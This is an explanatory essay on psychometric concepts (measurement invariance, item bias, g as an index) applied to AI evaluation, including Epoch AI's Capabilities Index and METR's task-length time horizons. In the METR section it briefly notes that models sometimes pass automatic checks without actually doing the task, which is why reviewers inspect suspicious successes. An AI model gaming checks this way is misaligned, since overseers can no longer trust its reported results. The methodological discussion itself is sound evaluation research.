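In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for invariance in five sets of older and newer results from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and found that it held in none of them. Scores on some subtests had risen by more or less than any change in the underlying factors could explain, so the gains were not simply a rise in g. The causes probably include more schooling, greater familiarity with abstract puzzles and a greater willingness to guess. Some of the gains may reflect real improvements in thinking, even if not in g.

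The rise in IQ scores has stopped or reversed in some places. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied more than 730,000 Norwegian men who took tests for military service. Scores rose for those born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had children can't explain it. In the United States, average scores on several kinds of reasoning fell between 2006 and 2018 in a large online sample, while scores on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes rose. The participants chose to take the test, however, and researchers have not shown that it measured the same thing throughout.

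### Questions that favour one group

Invariance can also fail on a single question. A question is biased if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. A lower success rate in one group is not enough to show bias, since that group may know less of what the test is meant to measure.

To look for bias in a question, researchers compare people who have about the same total score. Suppose 70% of English speakers in one score band answer the question correctly, against 50% of Swedish speakers in the same band. The odds of a correct answer are 7 to 3 for the English speakers and 1 to 1 for the Swedish speakers, a ratio of about 2.3. The researchers calculate this ratio for every band and average the results. An average near 1 suggests the question is fair. The American testing company ETS treats a ratio of about 1.9 or more as a sign of serious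 bias, if there are enough people to rule out chance.

Translation can make a question easier or harder. One English question asked where a bird with webbed feet was most likely to live. The Swedish version used the ordinary Swedish term for webbed feet, which literally means "swimming feet" and gives away the answer. Translation can also make a whole subtest unfair. Welsh number words take longer to say than English ones, so people can hold fewer of them in mind, and their memories look worse on a Welsh version of a digit memory test.

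This method uses the total score as the measure of equal ability, so it cannot detect bias if every question is unfair to the same group by the same amount. Test makers therefore also look at outside evidence, such as how well the scores predict school or job performance in each group.

The psychologist David Lubinski writes in a 2025 article that valid tests are "predictively unbiased", meaning that the same score predicts the same later performance in every demographic group, although average scores differ between groups. Shalizi, following Roger Millsap's statistical work, points out that being predictively unbiased is different from measuring ability equally well in every group.

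Suppose two groups have average true scores of 100 and 110, and a perfectly fair test has a reliability of .80 in each. If one person from each group scores 105, the person from the lower-scoring group has an expected true score of 104, because good luck probably helped a little, and the other person has an expected true score of 106. If later performance depends only on true ability, the same test score should predict slightly different results in the two groups. Equal predictions would suggest that the test is biased or that something else also affects performance. Equal predictions are useful evidence for a college that wants to forecast grades, but they don't prove that the test measures ability fairly.

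### If g is only a summary

Kovacs and Conway propose treating IQ as an index, like the OECD's Better Life Index, which combines measures of income, housing, health and other conditions into one figure. An index can be consistent and useful without causing anything. If they are right, IQs still rank people reliably and predict exam results as well as before, because those findings depend only on the scores.

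A high g would not explain why someone did well on a test, just as high socioeconomic status does not explain a high income, because income is part of what the status index adds up. Geneticists and neuroscientists would do better to study narrower abilities, such as working memory, that may have specific causes. If a programme raised pupils' IQs by improving their vocabulary, that would be no reason to expect their problem solving to improve.

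The choice of subtests would also matter more. A more varied battery estimates g better if g is real, but if IQ is an index, no mixture of subtests is the correct one, and the right weights depend on what the user wants to predict. A single IQ would also be least informative for people whose abilities are very uneven. Such people are most common among those with the highest scores, because different tests correlate less at high levels of ability. Kovacs and Conway recommend looking at the separate ability scores for people with uneven abilities.

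## General capability scores for AI models

Psychologists found the general factor in human abilities by giving many tests to many people and studying how the scores correlated. AI researchers can do the same by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a subtest. The results form a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a single score for each model can summarise much of the table.

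A strong general factor shows that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on the others, not that any of them can do everything. A hundred weak models could produce a strong general factor, just as a class of five-year-olds could.

### One factor in many benchmarks

The early studies had few models to work with. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Twenty-nine models is a very small sample for a factor analysis, so a different selection of models might easily have produced different factors.

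In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more data. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, but kept only 591 because many were near-copies. They sorted the questions into 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The tests correlated .73 on average, compared with .45 to .50 for mental tests in people, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Besides the general factor, they found one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge, although they had expected one for each of the four kinds of test.

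Part of the difference from people comes from test reliability. Models don't get tired, so their tests can contain thousands of questions, which makes the scores more reliable. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about .75 to .80 in practice. Without measurement error, the human correlations would average about .6, still below the .73 for models.

The tests were also more alike than those in an IQ battery. None measured spatial ability, memory or speed. Nine of the 12 scores came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. The three knowledge scores correlated with each other at .98 or .99, so they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, a practice that Curry criticises in IQ testing.

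They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill that comes from training on similar material. An intelligence test should present new problems, but a language model's training data may include much of a benchmark's content. Similarly, good marks in every subject don't show whether a pupil revised for all of them or is quick to work things out.

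Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The table covered 14 benchmarks but was only 42% full, because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. Five well-known benchmarks test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and 19 models had scores on all five. The first principal component of those scores captured 90% of their variance.

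### Why models are not separate test takers

AI models are often related, unlike most people in a psychologist's sample, because many developers start from somebody else's model and train it a little further. Counting fifty versions of one popular model as fifty test takers makes a result look more certain than it is and lets that model's strengths and weaknesses shape the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got similar results whether they kept 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models, so near-copies alone don't explain their general factor. But even very different models learn from much of the same internet text and mostly share one basic design.

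Models also improve with time, which can produce a general factor even when benchmarks test unrelated skills. Suppose scores on two benchmarks don't correlate among models from the same year. Within each year, scores on both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and developers raise both averages by 20 points a year. Across three years of models, the two benchmarks will correlate .73. With five such benchmarks, the first component will capture 78% of the variance.

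The research group Epoch AI found a median pairwise correlation of .73 between model rankings on 17 benchmarks. It warns that benchmarks whose results cover many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the variance, and all the correlations remained positive, so the general factor is not just a result of newer models being better at everything. But this correction doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time. Companies often release a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the large one usually scores higher on every benchmark.

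Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. The first component captured 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. It captured 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, but that group had only four models and four benchmarks. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give about 60% on average, so the 64% is hardly evidence either way. No second factor passed a significance test in any group large enough to test, and Krakauer calls the split only suggestive.

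Krakauer also found that most of the correlations between benchmarks turned negative after subtracting the general component. Much of this pattern comes from the subtraction itself, though it looks as if models had to give up some knowledge to become better at programming. Subtracting a model's average from its scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations must average about −.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found an average of −.24.

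Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and many work on all of them at once. This makes scores rise together even if each benchmark needs separate work. Nothing closely similar happens with people's test scores, because nobody coaches a whole population on all the subtests of an IQ battery.

### Separating ability from size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated .54 with the general factor, and the gains were largest among models of up to about 10 billion parameters.

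Kearns argues that factor analyses of AI benchmarks often measure model size, though researchers call it something else. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 12 together, their spelling would correlate with their shoe size, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines two existing methods. Psychologists' factor models treat scores as imperfect signs of hidden abilities but don't account for an AI model's size, while computer scientists' scaling laws use size to predict performance but don't account for measurement error. In Kearns's model, size helps to predict each of several abilities, which then predict the scores, with some error. The model fitted results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard without the dominant factor that had served as a proxy for size. After allowing for the complexity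 of each model, it fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model. It also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and compared six possible structures by how well each predicted answers they had held back. They preferred the structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The general factor increased steadily with model size. Once they had accounted for it, larger models still had an advantage on a knowledge benchmark but almost none on two difficult reasoning benchmarks.

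Training methods had more specific effects. After accounting for the general factor, models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following benchmark and lower on a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. A single ability that raised or lowered all scores together could not produce this pattern. However, the study didn't assign training methods at random, so the models may have differed in other ways.

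Whether to remove the effect of model size from a score depends on the score's purpose. A customer who wants the best answers doesn't care whether they come from a larger model or a cleverer design, so a score that includes size is the right one. A researcher who wants to know whether reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities has to account for size, because both improve as models grow. Kearns's method is hard to apply to the leading commercial models, since their developers rarely publish their size. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used models that anyone can download, so their results may not hold for the strongest models.

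### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks are poor at tracking progress over several years, because models soon reach the top of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The formula, as Epoch AI gives it, is an item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

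C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability helps with most of them at once, and shallow when the questions range from easy to very hard.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. Model A scores 88%, which puts its capability two units above the benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 27%, which puts its capability one unit below, so A is three units more capable than B. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

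Suppose B also takes an easier benchmark with the same slope and scores 73%, which puts B one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. The easier benchmark must be two units below the harder one. Model C has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. C is therefore one unit below B and four below A, although A and C have never taken the same test. The formula predicts that C would score 12% on the harder benchmark, and Epoch AI could check this by running C on it.

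A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. An earlier version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's current overview lists 41 benchmarks.

Three of the models in the earlier version show how the links work. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on a benchmark of school mathematics. GPT-4 scored 92% on that benchmark and 1% on a much harder one based on competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems. Their ECIs were 98, 126 and 150. GPT-4 links the other two because it shares a benchmark with each, but the link is weak because both its scores are near the ends of the range. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 1% to 2% takes 0.7 units of capability, compared with 0.04 for 50% to 51%. A single lucky answer on the harder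 benchmark can therefore change the estimated distance considerably. The index needs many overlapping models and benchmarks to average out such errors.

Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a statistical fit determines the other models' scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Like IQ, the index has no true zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. A model's ECI can also change without any new tests of that model, because new results from other models can change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks.

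A model's settings also affect its score, as they did when researchers gave IQ tests to chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138 when it answered directly and 142.5 when it could reason at length first. Reasoning first also raised its score on the competition problems from 36% to 78%.

### Epoch's case for one score

Epoch AI's main argument for its index is that it lets researchers compare models released years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does this by connecting results from benchmarks that were useful at different times. Its capability estimates rise in a roughly straight line over time, although the formula doesn't use release dates or computing power.

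Epoch AI also tries to limit the errors in individual scores. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive an ECI. Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that developers can still train for particular benchmarks. It thinks companies that release downloadable models may do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders on the index than they are.

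Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper, and some of its researchers worked on it. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

The median correlation between the ECI and the benchmarks that go into it is .90, although for one benchmark it is only .46. Some correlation is automatic because the ECI is calculated from these benchmarks. Comparing different kinds of benchmark gives better evidence of general capability. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and others, and found a median correlation of .79 within a category and .68 between categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in coding, though some of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones.

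### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive and similar in size.

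The share of variance differs greatly from study to study:

| Analysis | Test takers | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 downloadable models | 12, mostly from one benchmark | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 well-known models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, release date removed | the same 19 models | the same 5 | 77% |
| Epoch AI | models with 8 or more scores | varied benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% |

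The share was lowest, at one half, in the analysis with the most varied tests, which included work in a simulated company, control of a computer's desktop and questions about videos. That is close to the figure for people, so the greater strength of the AI factor in the other studies may be due in large part to narrow tests and a wide range of models. The studies also used different statistical methods, so differences of a few percentage points between them mean little.

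The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was much smaller. It gave positive weight to agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst remarked that the component was simply Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The component's statistical significance was only borderline, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agents that write software.

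Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with g, since a single ability and several overlapping ones can produce the same correlations.

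"Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent view. If one ability controlled everything, Anthropic's work on agents should have made its models equally outstanding at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra later showed the reverse pattern, with the best results in mathematics but not in software engineering. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, since they would have less reason to pay for it if a single ability improved everything. But it notes that such training might also improve performance on other tasks. Early language models did well on many tasks after learning little more than to predict the next word of ordinary web text, as we would expect in a deep world.

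A good test would be to give models a benchmark that measures something unusual and that nobody has trained for. If scores on it closely followed the general component, that would support the deep view. Developers seldom reveal what data they train their models on, so it is hard to know what counts as unusual. The choice of benchmark could also bias the result, since benchmarks on which top models fail attract the most attention.

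The answer matters for predicting progress. If the contingent view is right, models can keep improving at everything only while developers can afford the data and computing power for each new skill, and they would be less dependable on tasks that nobody thought to train for. If the deep view is right, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at jobs its developers never considered.

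The ECI is the same in both worlds, but it is less informative about a particular task in the contingent one. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146 and scored 10% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini had an ECI of 142 at its medium setting and scored 19%. Someone who used the ECI to choose between them for help with mathematics would have picked the model with the lower FrontierMath score. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

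### Where the equal steps come from

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, the index is an interval scale, and a steeper line on a chart means faster progress.

As in any item response model, the steps are equal only because of the curve Epoch AI chose. If it had used a bell curve, the gaps between scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% would be 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49 units instead of one unit each, so the last gap would be a fifth smaller than the first. The two curves are so similar in shape that it would be hard to tell from real benchmark results which one fits better.

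We can also make larger changes to the scale, such as relabelling three models with ECIs of 130, 140 and 150 as 1, 2 and 4. If we redraw every benchmark's curve to suit the new labels, the formula predicts exactly the same scores. But the second improvement is now twice as big as the first, so progress that was steady on the old scale accelerates on the new one.

With the original labels, a single shape of curve, shifted and stretched, fits all the benchmarks reasonably well. This is a sensible reason to prefer them, but it rests on a preference for simplicity, and real benchmarks follow the logistic curve only roughly. There is also no obvious reason why the same curve should fit both a multiple-choice test and a set of long programming jobs.

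Every relabelling of this kind keeps the models in the same order, and the index can still be used to study change. Epoch AI concedes that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, so steady gains on the index meant increasingly large gains in task length.

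### Did progress speed up in 2024?

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI connects this with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that from then on, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

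Some of the acceleration may come from the benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Adding these benchmarks makes a general score favour models that reason well, just as adding three throwing events to the decathlon would raise the standing of strong throwers even if nobody threw any further.

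The newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes. In an earlier version of the index, their slopes averaged about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. The fitting procedure pulls slopes towards each other to prevent noisy data from producing extreme values, and without this pull the ratio was about 2. If 2 is correct, the index overstated gains on new benchmarks by about a third, relative to gains on older ones. Correcting this would reduce a 90% acceleration to roughly 43%. But slopes estimated without the pull are noisier and may be too high, so the true correction could be smaller.

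To check its finding on other measures, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not.

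The three positive results aren't independent confirmations. The mathematics index uses some of the same benchmarks as the ECI, and the task-length measure also combines easier and harder sets of tasks, so a change of test could affect all three. WeirdML is less open to this problem because it is one benchmark throughout, but it covers few skills and might miss a real acceleration in others.

Reasoning models brought large gains on old problems as well as new ones, so it would be surprising if the whole acceleration came from the tests. It is much clearer that progress sped up than by how much. Researchers could estimate the size of the change more precisely by testing all the models released before and after 2024 on the same set of benchmarks, with questions ranging from very easy to very hard.

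### How much error is in a ranking

Even without these doubts about the scale, an ECI is an estimate. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, with a 90% range of 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about two weeks earlier, scored 144.6, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, so o3 was probably but not certainly the more capable model. The range for o1-mini was 5 points wide, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced that the index moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to improve its estimates of uncertainty. This kind of model combines the scores with stated assumptions about which values are plausible. Such ranges describe the error if the formula is right, but they can't show whether developers have trained for the tests.

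Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard among the benchmarks, the models' basic designs, who submitted them and their further training. The benchmarks accounted for 43%, but a hard benchmark lowers every model's score and so does little to change the ranking. Of the remaining variation, the submitter accounted for 15%, the basic design for 7% and the kind of further training for 3%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these factors or was unexplained.

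Part of the submitter's share reflects real differences in ability, since a skilled team may build a better model by choosing better training data. But it misleads anyone who uses the leaderboard to decide which basic design works best, because a careful team can outrank a careless one that has a better design.

Hardy and colleagues also found that results on some questions were more closely correlated than any of their six structures could explain. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to what its questions have in common.

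They then adjusted for these influences and ranked the models again by the general factor. The new ranking correlated .86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

Random error alone is unlikely to explain this. If both rankings followed bell curves and correlated .86, nearly half of the top 1% should have stayed there. Perhaps the models at the very top had been heavily tuned for the six benchmarks, which would raise their average score more than their general factor. The two rankings may also measure slightly different things, since a model exceptionally good at following instructions gains more on the leaderboard than on the general factor. In either case, a developer choosing a model to build on would do better to take several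 from the top tenth and test them on the intended task than to pick the one in first place.

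## Task length: using human working time as the ruler for AI

A general capability score such as the ECI can rank AI models, but its points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a research non-profit, measures models in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

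The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model spends on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR mostly uses tasks from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. It pays professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A single slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5.

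METR then runs the model six times on every task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers check suspicious successes, because models sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the job. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and σ is the logistic curve used in the ECI. The slope α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.

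Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%.

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours, an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result greatly.

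A model's 50% horizon describes its average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent. Testing a model on new tasks therefore gives more information than repeating the old ones.

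### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Their 170 tasks took people from a few seconds to many hours, and skilled people spent more than 2,500 hours on timed attempts. The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that people earned extra money for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The twelve models had no time limit.

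GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. This is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

Growth has been faster since 2024, but its estimated speed depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). This raised the estimated growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

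By May 2026 the larger set was also nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

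Time horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the assumed curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Small samples affected estimates even in the original study. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR's fit gave it a horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, and this lowered the whole curve.

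Collecting more long tasks is expensive. If four people each spend 30 hours on one task, that takes 120 hours of skilled labour, and some of them may fail the task. In the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Many longer jobs also can't be checked automatically. The November report therefore included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

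### What a horizon depends on

A time horizon has a true zero. It is also easier to interpret, since most people can picture two hours of work, while a score of 70% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. A horizon should also depend less on the mix of tasks. Adding a hundred one-minute tasks would raise a strong model's percentage score but leave its horizon unchanged if the curve were exactly right.

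Real results follow the curve only roughly, so solving more tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all the short tasks it failed, METR's method would have given it a horizon about 25% lower. The extra successes would have made the fitted curve steeper, so it would have crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

A task's measured length depends on the people METR timed. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they were usually new to the project. In the original study, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on a handful of jobs from maintaining METR's software. At those ratios, a job that METR records as two hours would take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes. METR therefore recommends comparing a model's horizon with the work of a new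 employee or a freelancer.

Some errors of this kind affect the horizons but not their growth rate. If METR had timed people who worked twice as fast on everything, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several changes to the analysis, and none moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people timed would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours.

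METR's average also leaves out people who failed. If three people finish a task in four, five and six hours and a fourth gives up after eight, METR would record the task's length as 4.9 hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. When ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that some of the people timed on research tasks could use language models. This made those tasks look shorter, so horizons may be too low for that reason too.

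An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time too. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The definition of success matters as much as the timing. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. If they rejected half of the passing work at every task length, a model would have to pass the tests on every task to succeed on half of them, so its 50% horizon would shrink almost to nothing. This comparison is too harsh on the models because the people METR timed only had to pass the automatic tests, and maintainers would probably reject some of their work too.

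### Does exponential growth in task length mean exponential growth in ability?

Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time a task takes people. If AI models improve by one step every 3.6 months, their ability grows at a steady rate, but their horizon doubles with each step. On this view, horizons grow exponentially because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty.

METR's data fit this reading well. A model's horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points added to its total score. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability with an item response model that used human time only as a guide to a task's difficulty. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The same results therefore form a steep upward curve when plotted in hours and a much straighter line when plotted as estimated ability.

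Treating hours as equal units of ability also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 719. By that measure, the 426-minute gain from one update was larger than all earlier progress in AI. The margins of error are wide, but few people would accept that conclusion.

Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports part of the argument. A few answers usually take very long, and the logarithms of all the answer times come closer to a bell curve than the times themselves. In 2006 the Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a model in which the question and the person each multiply the answer time. One question might take everybody about three times as long as another, and a fast person might need half as long as a slow one on both. It therefore makes sense to compare working times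 as ratios.

But van der Linden treated a person's speed as separate from their ability, and the time a question needs as separate from its difficulty. Adding up a long column of figures takes longer than solving a short riddle, but many more people will get the sum right. Most of this research also concerns questions that take seconds or minutes, so it is weak evidence about jobs that take days, and it doesn't show that every doubling of working time is an equal step in difficulty.

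Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human working time don't always correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI models. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that took 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises in a similarly uneven way among longer tasks.

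Horizons could also double because models make fewer mistakes. Suppose a job consists of many steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. Halving its error rate, so that it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, doubles its horizon to 138 steps. Whether that counts as a small or a large gain in ability again depends on the choice of scale.

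One good argument for plotting hours is that employers pay for time, so a model that can take over an eight-hour job may save them eight times as much as one that can take over a one-hour job, however hard the two jobs are. On that scale, the 426 minutes that Opus 4.6 gained over Opus 4.5 count as much as any other 426 minutes of paid work. This argument justifies using the horizon to measure what AI could be worth, but it doesn't show that equal increases in the horizon are equal increases in ability. A model's economic value also depends on how much working time people actually save.

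### Do longer horizons mean more useful work?

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. But METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, knowledge of past events and goals that no program can check.

Even on a suitable task, the time saved depends on how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose a job would take a person two hours and the model succeeds half the time. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person always spends those 20 minutes and has a 50% chance of then spending two hours on the job anyway, which averages 80 minutes. This saves a third of the time. If checking takes an hour, the average is 120 minutes and the model saves no time.

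In METR's first developer trial, published in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 jobs on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each job, and they took 19% longer when they could. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. The best models then had horizons of about an hour, but that figure was based on how long METR's contractors took, and programmers who know a project can do such jobs much faster.

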